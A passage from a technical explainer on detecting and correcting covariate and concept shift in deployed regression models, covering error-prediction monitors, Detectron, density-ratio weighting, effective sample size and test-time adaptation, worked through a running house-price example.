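| Inputs move to N(2, 1) | 64% | 3.31 |
| Inputs move to N(0, 0.25) | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| Inputs move to N(0.8, 0.36) | 8% | 0.36 |
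| Every outcome rises by 1 | 10% | 1.43 |

The method would give the right answer for all three covariate shifts, two of which are benign. It would miss the concept shift in the last row, because the error model also uses only the inputs.

#### Results and assumptions

Amoukou and colleagues simulated 7,273 shifts on four tabular datasets, two of them for regression (California house prices and bike rentals). They removed most of the training rows with, for example, high values of one feature, then gradually brought such rows back after the model's release. Even using the true errors, a test for a higher average error raised an alarm in only 1,218 cases, and a test for a larger share of high errors did so in 2,971. The number of shifts that count as harmful therefore depends heavily on how harm is defined.

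The new method detected 83% of the shifts that were harmful by the second definition, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the shifts that were harmful by the first definition, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error models explained only 10–26% of the variance in the errors. On census data from different US states and years, where the task was to classify incomes, the new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and under 2% of its alarms were false.

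The false-alarm guarantee requires that cases with a high predicted error but a low true one don't become a larger share of all cases. This held in only about half of the simulated shifts, although the violations were often smaller than 1 percentage point. The condition is hard to meet because a shift can cause more cases to be flagged. If a fifth of flagged homes have small errors both before and after the shift to N(2,1), their share of all homes still rises from 2% to 13%.

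The simulations also gave the error model an advantage. The researchers removed rows only from the first model's training data, so the error model apparently had outcomes for the kinds of input that later returned. It would have none for homes unlike any that had sold before.

### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

A small number of outcomes can remove the need to trust a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use an auxiliary model to guess the missing outcomes, then correct for its mistakes:

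estimated loss = average loss on unlabelled cases, using guessed outcomes
+ (average loss on labelled cases, using true outcomes − average loss on the same cases, using guessed outcomes).

The method was formulated for classification, but the same arithmetic would work for prediction intervals. Suppose 12% of unsold homes have guessed prices outside their intervals. Among sold homes, 14% of guessed prices and 20% of true prices fall outside. The guesses therefore understate the miss rate for sold homes by 6 points, and adding those points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18% for unsold homes.

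The estimate is right on average however bad the auxiliary model is. A good model makes the estimate less variable, which tightens the confidence bound and triggers the alarm earlier. The full method also multiplies both guessed terms by a weight that it learns from past data, so that it relies less on poor guesses.

In the main test, an image classifier received gradually noisier photographs, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled photographs at each step. The true error crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a method using only the labelled photographs. A method without any labels raised no alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using only labelled data. These gains are modest. The experiments also allowed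 a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is much looser than the usual 5%.

The labelled cases have to be a random sample of current cases, or the correction will be biased. Recently sold homes may not be a random sample, because overpriced homes take longer to sell. An agency could avoid this bias by paying for independent valuations of a random sample of homes, if it accepts a valuation in place of a sale price.

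### Disagreement between retrained models

Another approach tests whether the training data determine the predictions on the new inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on a batch of new data. Agreement takes priority because disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than agreeing on one more training example. Detectron repeats this on held-out batches from the original distribution and raises an alarm if disagreement was unusually easy on the new batch.

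The test works well on very small samples. The next table gives the percentage of batches in which each method detected a shift between heart-disease patients from different health systems, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Method | 10 patients | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (entropy version) | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 11% | 36% | 66% |
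| KS tests on the model's outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% |

On tissue images from different hospitals, Detectron detected 97% of shifts with only 10 images, compared with 42% for the best alternative. But the deployed classifiers were less accurate on all the shifted datasets, so these results don't show how Detectron responds to shifts that don't reduce accuracy.

Amoukou and colleagues tested whether alarms indicate worse predictions, using health-survey data with both harmful and benign shifts. With at least 2,000 new cases, Detectron detected 96–98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40–74% of the harmful shifts, and 2–4% of its alarms were false. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Detectron, because with 100 cases and no shift it raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 runs, when a correctly calibrated 5% test would raise about 85. They also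 describe a case in which the deployed classifier makes no errors on the new data, but another classifier that fits the training data equally well disagrees with it there.

Detectron was built for classifiers. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest that a regression version could train new models to maximize the error on new data, but they left this to future work.

#### Bootstrap uncertainty for regression

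Mougan and Nielsen designed their monitor for regression. They refit the model many times on random resamples of the training data and measure how much the predictions vary at each new input. They then add an estimate of the remaining error to get a prediction interval, and use this uncertainty as a stand-in for the model's error.

To test it, they sorted each of eight regression datasets by one feature, trained on the middle third and moved a window of 50 rows across the whole range. They put the monitor's signal and the model's true mean squared error on a common scale, then averaged the absolute difference between them over the two outer thirds. A lower average means that the signal tracked the error more closely.

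| Regression model | Bootstrap uncertainty | KS statistic on inputs | KS statistic on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Poisson | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The bootstrap did best for every model except the random forest, but its lead was usually small compared with the variation between datasets (standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.38). For random forests, the KS statistic on the inputs was clearly better, although the paper calls the two methods "on par". None of the methods followed the error closely. A signal that never changed would score about 0.8 if the errors were roughly normal.

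The bootstrap was more convincing at identifying which inputs mattered. In a test on house prices, the researchers shifted living area, basement area and a column of random noise by five standard deviations each. The KS statistic flagged all three. They then trained another model to predict the bootstrap's uncertainty estimates from the inputs and calculated each input's contribution, which was large for the two areas and small for the noise.

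Methods based on disagreement can miss prediction errors when the model is misspecified. With 1,000 training homes, straight lines fitted to different resamples typically differ by less than 0.1 at x = 2, so the interval there is less than 1% wider than the residual error alone would make it. But the true average price is 0.9 above the line. The fitted lines are close together because they are all wrong in the same way. A regression version of Detectron that used only straight lines would have the same problem.

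### Replaying the shift on old data

Once a team knows what has changed, it can reproduce the change on reference data with known outcomes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that recorded inputs may change because the population has changed or because the data pipeline has a fault. For instance, a failed database join can make active customers look inactive without making them more likely to leave.

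Suppose the garden entry is suddenly missing for 60% of homes, and large homes have become more common. The analyst deletes the garden entry from a random 60% of reference homes and fills the gaps as the live system does. They then give large homes more weight, calculating the weights only from columns that the fault didn't affect. To estimate the model's current error, they run it on these altered rows and compare its predictions with the known prices. Repeating the test with the garden entries restored shows how much a repair would help.

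The researchers added artificial faults to real datasets that already contained population changes. The only regression task was predicting the logarithm of trip durations. When a fault changed how the pipeline calculated certain inputs, estimates of the model's mean absolute error that assumed no change in performance were off by 0.131 on average. Reweighting alone reduced this only to 0.128, while reproducing both the fault and the population change reduced it to 0.014. When the faults only delayed recent data, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.017 to 0.013.

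In a twelve-week example with a model that predicted which customers would leave a music service, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. A failed join affected many customers one week, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed payment code mattered more. In the last week, fixing an out-of-date table would have slightly lowered the performance measure.

These tests assumed that the team had already identified the faults, and the estimates became less accurate when some remained unidentified. The method also can't reproduce a concept shift, because the old outcomes reflect the old relation between inputs and outcomes. In week 8 of the example, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance. The proportion of customers who left nearly doubled that same week, but Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

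### What to check before retraining

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that recent detectors of harmful shifts, including WATCH and the error-prediction method above, don't include a protocol for what to do after an alarm. After an alarm on the inputs, a sensible order would be:

1. Look for pipeline faults, such as missing values, changed units and out-of-date tables. These call for a repair. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty data and leave it wrong again once someone fixed the fault.
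2. Find out which inputs moved and whether they matter for the outcome, including any that the model ignores.
3. Estimate the current error from reference cases that resemble the new ones. If there are hardly any, the error is unknown, and it may be safer to withhold those predictions or send them to a person.
4. Obtain outcomes for a random sample of recent cases. By the three-standard-error criterion, detecting a rise in interval misses from 9% to 14% takes about 300 outcomes.
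5. Retrain if the error exceeds the tolerance and there are enough new outcomes to fit a better model.

If the decisions are high-stakes, the team may need to restrict the model's use while it works through these steps.

Predictions can also get worse without an alarm. A monitor that uses only the inputs can't detect a change in home prices if the inputs look the same as before. A monitor that uses outcomes may have too few of them to detect a change. With 50 outcomes and a simple confidence bound, the interval monitor described above would raise an alarm only if the observed miss rate exceeded about 36%, so it would probably miss a rise from 9% to 25%. An average can also stay steady while errors grow for one group of homes and shrink for another. A team should therefore collect a random sample of outcomes regularly, even when there is no alarm, and check the errors separately for the groups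 that matter most.

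## How does correcting for a shift differ from detecting it?

Detecting a shift requires only evidence that the new data differ from the old. Correcting for it means changing the model to predict well on the new inputs, which requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Without new outcomes, it also requires assuming that the relation between input and outcome has not changed.

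Correcting for a shift requires much more information than detecting it. In the running example, suppose homes become two standard deviations larger in one town and two standard deviations smaller in another. Because the training density is symmetric, log p(x) has the same distribution in both towns, and a monitor that tracks it can't distinguish them. But the best-fitting line is −0.9 + 2.2x in the first town and −0.9 − 0.2x in the second.

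### Shimodaira's weighted log-likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters with the highest average log p(y|x) over the training data, so the model fits best where training inputs were common. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) proposed multiplying each observation's log p(y|x) by the density ratio w(x) before averaging.

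To see why this works, write r(y|x) for the true density of the outcome given the input, p(x) for the old input density and q(x) for the new one. The expected value of a weighted term under the old data is

∫∫ [q(x)/p(x)] log p(y|x) r(y|x) p(x) dy dx = ∫∫ log p(y|x) r(y|x) q(x) dy dx.

The old density cancels, so the right-hand side is the expected predictive score on the new inputs. The old outcomes can therefore replace new ones that have not yet been observed. This works only if r is the same before and after the shift, because the old outcomes came from the old r.

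For the shift to N(2,1), the density ratio is w(x) = exp(2x − 2). A home of average size gets a weight of 0.14, one that is one standard deviation above average gets 1, and one that is three standard deviations above gets 55. With unlimited training data, the weighted fit is the line −0.9 + 2.2x with a variance of 0.43. It scores −0.997 on the new inputs, compared with −4.346 for the original line. On the old inputs, the corrected line scores −4.346 and the original scores −0.997. Weighting only changes where the line fits well, because a straight line can't follow the curve everywhere.

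### When the model is correct, weighting only adds noise

The correct quadratic needs no such choice, because the same coefficients are best for every input distribution. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, weighting by the density ratio is best if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere in between, and he proposed choosing them with a variant of Akaike's information criterion.

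That result compared only different ways of weighting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that for a correct parametric model and a large enough sample, no method of any kind can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The excess loss on the new inputs is of the order

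Tr(I_new I_old⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training observations and I is the Fisher information matrix, computed with the new or the old inputs. The inverse of I_old describes how uncertain the parameters are, and I_new describes how much errors in them matter for the new predictions. For the three coefficients of the quadratic, the trace is 3 without a shift and 23 for the shift to N(2,1). Half the trace divided by n gives the losses of 0.015 and 0.115 nats calculated earlier for 100 homes.

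Weighting the quadratic would multiply the second loss by 55 in large samples. With 10,000 homes, that loss would rise from about 0.001 nats to 0.06, with no benefit.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct. I doubt this argument is enough for a deployed regression model. A flexible model can be close to the truth where training data are plentiful and far from it elsewhere, and the sample size the theorem requires grows with the number of parameters. They also point out that for some nonparametric methods, unweighted fitting is provably not the best choice.

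### How many observations are left after weighting?

Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all weights are the same. *FOSSIL* (2025) traces the formula to survey sampling and importance sampling. The weights average 1 over the training distribution, so n_eff is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that, for a bounded loss, the same mean square limits the variance of the weighted loss, and uses this to justify penalizing large weights during the estimation of the ratio.

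In the running example, a shift of the average by m standard deviations has a mean squared weight of exp(m²):

| New inputs | Original line's score | Best line's score | 1,000 training homes count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0.5, 1) | −1.108 | −0.997 | 779 |
| N(1, 1) | −1.520 | −0.997 | 368 |
| N(2, 1) | −4.346 | −0.997 | 18 |
| N(3, 1) | −13.24 | −0.997 | 0.1 |

The most damaging shifts are the easiest to detect and the hardest to correct. A handful of homes from N(3,1) would trigger any sensible alarm, but a thousand old homes contain almost no information about them. Correction gets harder with more inputs, since the mean squared weights of independent inputs multiply. If ten inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, 1,000 old homes count as only 82 after weighting.

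A contraction is much easier to correct. For the shift to N(0, 0.25), no weight exceeds 2, and 1,000 weighted homes have an effective sample size of 661. However, refitting the line only raises its score from −0.860 to −0.748.

The formula can overestimate the effective sample size. For N(2,1), half of the mean squared weight comes from homes more than four standard deviations above average, and a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. The formula often gives 50 or more instead of 18 when applied to the weights in such a sample. A low value is therefore a reliable warning, but a moderate value after a large shift is only weak evidence that the correction is sound.

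#### Partial weighting

A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. For the shift to N(2,1), taking square roots (λ = 0.5) gives the line 1.6x, which scores −1.520 on the new inputs. That recovers more than four fifths of the lost score, and the 1,000 homes now have an effective sample size of 368.

The best power depends on the noise, the severity of the shift and how wrong the model is, none of which the analyst knows exactly. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) therefore fits a linear model with each of 11 powers from 0 to 1 and averages the fits, using a criterion that balances bias against variance. In its simulations, ordinary least squares did well with few observations and noisy outcomes. Stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell, because the bias of the wrong model then mattered more.

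They also predicted the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 from 2016 birth records. The table shows how far each method's mean squared error was above that of the best method in each draw, in thousandths of a square kilogram.

| Labelled births from 2016 | No weighting | Full weighting | Averaging over powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

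Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and capping the largest tenth of the weights hardly helped. The differences are small in absolute terms. A real eight-year gap may also include some change in the relation between inputs and output, which no weighting could fix.

### Estimating the density ratio

Estimating w(x) by dividing one estimated density by another magnifies errors where the training density is low, which is where the largest weights are. A team that already monitors log p(x) has one of the two densities, but its estimate may not be accurate enough for this purpose. At x = 3, the training density is 0.0044 and the true ratio is 55. Underestimating the training density by 0.003, an error barely visible on a plot, triples the ratio to about 170.

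Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of teaching slides on covariate shift, give two further reasons to estimate the ratio directly. The ratio can be smoother than either density, and it may depend on fewer inputs. If a price model has 20 inputs and only floor area has shifted, independently of the others, the ratio depends on floor area alone, while each density estimate has to describe all 20. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio from the old and new inputs, without outcomes.

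A classifier that tells old inputs from new ones gives the ratio c/(1 − c) described earlier if the two groups are the same size. Otherwise, the analyst multiplies c/(1 − c) by the number of old inputs divided by the number of new ones. The classifier has to be well calibrated near 1, since raising c from 0.98 to 0.99 raises c/(1 − c) from 49 to 99.

**KLIEP**, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, comes from Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. It works as follows:

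1. Place smooth bumps on a random selection of the new inputs, and model the ratio as a weighted sum of the bumps with no negative coefficients.
2. Choose the coefficients that maximize the average of log w(x) over the new inputs.
3. While doing so, keep the average of w(x) over the training inputs equal to 1, so that w(x)p(x) is a proper density.
4. Choose the width of the bumps by holding out some of the new inputs and comparing the average of log w(x) on them.

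The problem has no false maxima, so a simple search finds the best coefficients. With the true ratio, the expected value of the quantity in step 2 is the divergence KL(q‖p), which is 2 nats for the shift to N(2,1). Zhang, Xie and Zhang used KLIEP for the birth weights.

**Least squares** minimizes the average squared error of the estimated ratio ŵ over the training distribution. Expanding the square gives

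½ E_p[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] + a constant,

because averaging ŵw over the old inputs is the same as averaging ŵ over the new ones. The unknown ratio now appears only in the constant. If ŵ is a weighted sum of fixed functions and the coefficients are otherwise unrestricted, a single system of linear equations gives the answer.

**Kernel mean matching** finds one weight per training row instead of estimating the ratio as a function. It chooses weights that make the reweighted training rows as similar as possible to the new inputs, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. The weights must lie between 0 and a chosen limit and average about 1. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that the method gives no weights for other inputs, so the analyst can't choose the kernel's width by checking the ratio on held-out data.

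#### Inputs that the training data never contained

If no houseboats sold during the training period and some are selling now, the density ratio for houseboats is infinite, and the training data has no houseboat rows to weight. Feng and Tian call this case "not fixable in general", and Sugiyama and colleagues exclude it by assuming the training density is positive everywhere.

Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted fitting requires the density ratio to stay below a fixed limit. The ratio exp(2x − 2) has no limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the shift to N(2,1), although every home size has a positive density under both distributions.

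A likelihood monitor can show which new inputs the correction is unlikely to cover, because their log p(x) is very low.

### Validation needs the same weights

After a shift, an ordinary validation score measures the model's performance on inputs the team no longer receives. On held-out old homes, the original line scores −0.997 and the corrected line scores −4.346, so a team using ordinary validation would reject the correction. Multiplying each held-out term by w(x) reverses the two scores in expectation, so the team would select the corrected line.

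The weighted score can also estimate an unchanged model's current loss, as in the replay tests described earlier. Like the weighted fit, this estimate is noisy because 1,000 held-out homes count as about 18 after weighting.

Sugiyama and colleagues also warn that weighted validation can choose between regression models once the weights are fixed, but can't choose the weights themselves, because each candidate set would change the score used to judge it. KLIEP therefore has its own validation step.

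### Better models and new outcomes

A correct model doesn't need weights, so another response to covariate shift is to use a more flexible model. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, compared the second version of TabPFN, with no adjustment for the shift, to methods designed for it. In their simulations, five sixths of the training inputs fell in the lower half of the range, and the same share of the test inputs fell in the upper half. This shift is moderate, and weighting for it gives 1,000 training points an effective sample size of 238. One of the other methods, pseudo-labelling, uses one model's predictions of the new outcomes to tune a second model. For four of the five curves, TabPFN beat pseudo-labelling and, with 800 or more training points, matched or beat a version of pseudo-labelling that used the true average outcomes.

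The next experiments used two real datasets, on aerofoil noise and concrete strength, with the test rows resampled to favour some inputs over others. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Dataset and shift | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, weighted | Pseudo-labelling | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise, first | 11.64 | 11.74 | 14.12 | 3.11 |
| Aerofoil noise, second | 3.57 | 3.60 | 8.99 | 1.65 |
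| Concrete strength, first | 5.73 | 5.28 | 97.23 | 2.56 |
| Concrete strength, second | 7.80 | 6.99 | 120.60 | 4.95 |

Weighting changed the error of the boosted trees by at most 10%, within the variation between repetitions. Replacing them with TabPFN reduced the error by 37% to 73%. On this evidence, choosing a better model matters much more than weighting an ordinary one. But resampling can't create inputs outside the range of the original data, so these tests don't include extrapolation. On the redshift benchmark described earlier, where most of the shifted galaxies were outside the usual training range, a later version of TabPFN still lost 0.68 nats.

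*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) explains why PFNs can fail without warning. They are pre-trained on synthetic tables in which the context rows and the rows to predict come from the same distribution, and their predictions rely on this being true in use. A variant called Drift-Resilient TabPFN is trained on synthetic data that change over time, but in tests on 14 classification datasets, every shift that harmed the ordinary model also harmed the variant.

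Adapting such models to particular data has mixed results too. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tried to raise TabPFN's classification accuracy for whichever group had the lowest. That accuracy rose from 60% to 70% in Arizona and from 64% to 72% in Michigan, but fell from 77% to 71% in Massachusetts.

After a large shift, new outcomes are much more useful than reweighted old ones. In the running example, a line fitted to 50 sales from N(2,1) would have an expected mean squared error of about 0.46, close to the best possible 0.43. The team would need neither a density ratio nor any assumption about the old relation. With a model like TabPFN, retraining can simply mean adding the new rows to the context. If the relation is unchanged, the old rows are also still useful.

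### Adapting without outcomes

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using only the new inputs. In *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026) report that most methods minimize entropy, meaning they adjust a classifier to make it more certain about the new inputs. This assumes that the classes form separate clusters, so the boundaries should run through the empty regions between them. Corrales and Ríos Insua warn that repeated updates can make the model unstable or cause it to forget what it learned in training.

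Regression has no classes to separate. A model that predicts a normal distribution could reduce its entropy just by shrinking the variance, which would make it overconfident without making its predictions more accurate. Regression methods often use feature alignment instead. They record the mean and spread of a network's internal features on the training data, then adjust the network until the mean and spread of its features on the new inputs match.

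*Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (2024) found that plain alignment was ineffective or even harmful for regression, because the features occupy a small part of the feature space and many of them hardly affect the output. Its method aligns only the directions that matter for the prediction. *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* (2026) continues this line of work and describes alignment as particularly suitable for regression, since it needs neither labels nor an extra training task.

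#### The same inputs can call for opposite corrections

Alignment and weighting make opposite assumptions about what caused the shift. Suppose the recorded floor areas move from N(0,1) to N(2,1). Homes may have become larger, or a faulty instrument may be adding 2 to every reading. In the second case, the homes and their prices have not changed, but the relation between the *recorded* area and the price has.

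For the straight line, alignment means subtracting 2 from every reading before predicting. The table gives the mean squared error of each response.

| Response | Homes really are larger | The instrument adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the line alone | 3.31 | 4.43 |
| Refit with weights | 0.43 | 12.11 |
| Align the inputs | 12.11 | 0.43 |

Each correction is as good as possible in one case and much worse than doing nothing in the other. The recorded inputs are identical in both cases, so no density model or ratio estimate can distinguish them. Someone has to inspect the instrument or obtain a few sale prices to find out which case applies.

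A milder change in the relation can also go unnoticed. Suppose homes really are larger and every price has also risen by 1. The weighted line then scores −2.160 on the new data, but weighted validation still gives −0.997 because it uses the old prices. If prices rise while the inputs stay the same, every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect.

An error monitor that allows for the shift in the inputs, such as WATCH, can catch these mistakes once outcomes arrive.

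### A corrected model needs a new baseline

A correction changes what counts as a normal log-likelihood. Suppose the team adopts the line −0.9 + 2.2x and recalculates its baseline by scoring the old reference homes. The baseline falls to −4.346, while live sales score about −0.997. The log-likelihood of live sales could then fall by more than 3 nats before the monitor detected anything unusual.

Keeping the old baseline of −0.997 works for this shift only because the line misses the same amount of curvature under any normal distribution with a variance of 1. After the contraction to N(0, 0.25), the refitted line scores −0.748, so the old baseline would hide a loss of 0.25 nats.

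The input density also needs a new baseline. Homes from N(2,1) have an average log-density of −3.419 under the original N(0,1), so the alarm would keep firing. If the team refits the density to the new homes, the average returns to −1.419. It would then fall to −3.419 if the old market came back, and an alarm would be useful in that case because the corrected line predicts poorly for ordinary homes.

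The best reference data are held-out sales from after the shift. Until there are enough of them, the team can weight the old reference homes by w(x), but the effective sample will be small, as described above, and the weights won't correct for a change in the relation between a home's features and its price.

A model that adapts continually has no fixed baseline, and it can adapt to a real change before its own monitor detects the change. The frozen copy recommended earlier avoids this. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue for placing a detector ahead of any adapter, partly so that it can flag problems the adapter causes.
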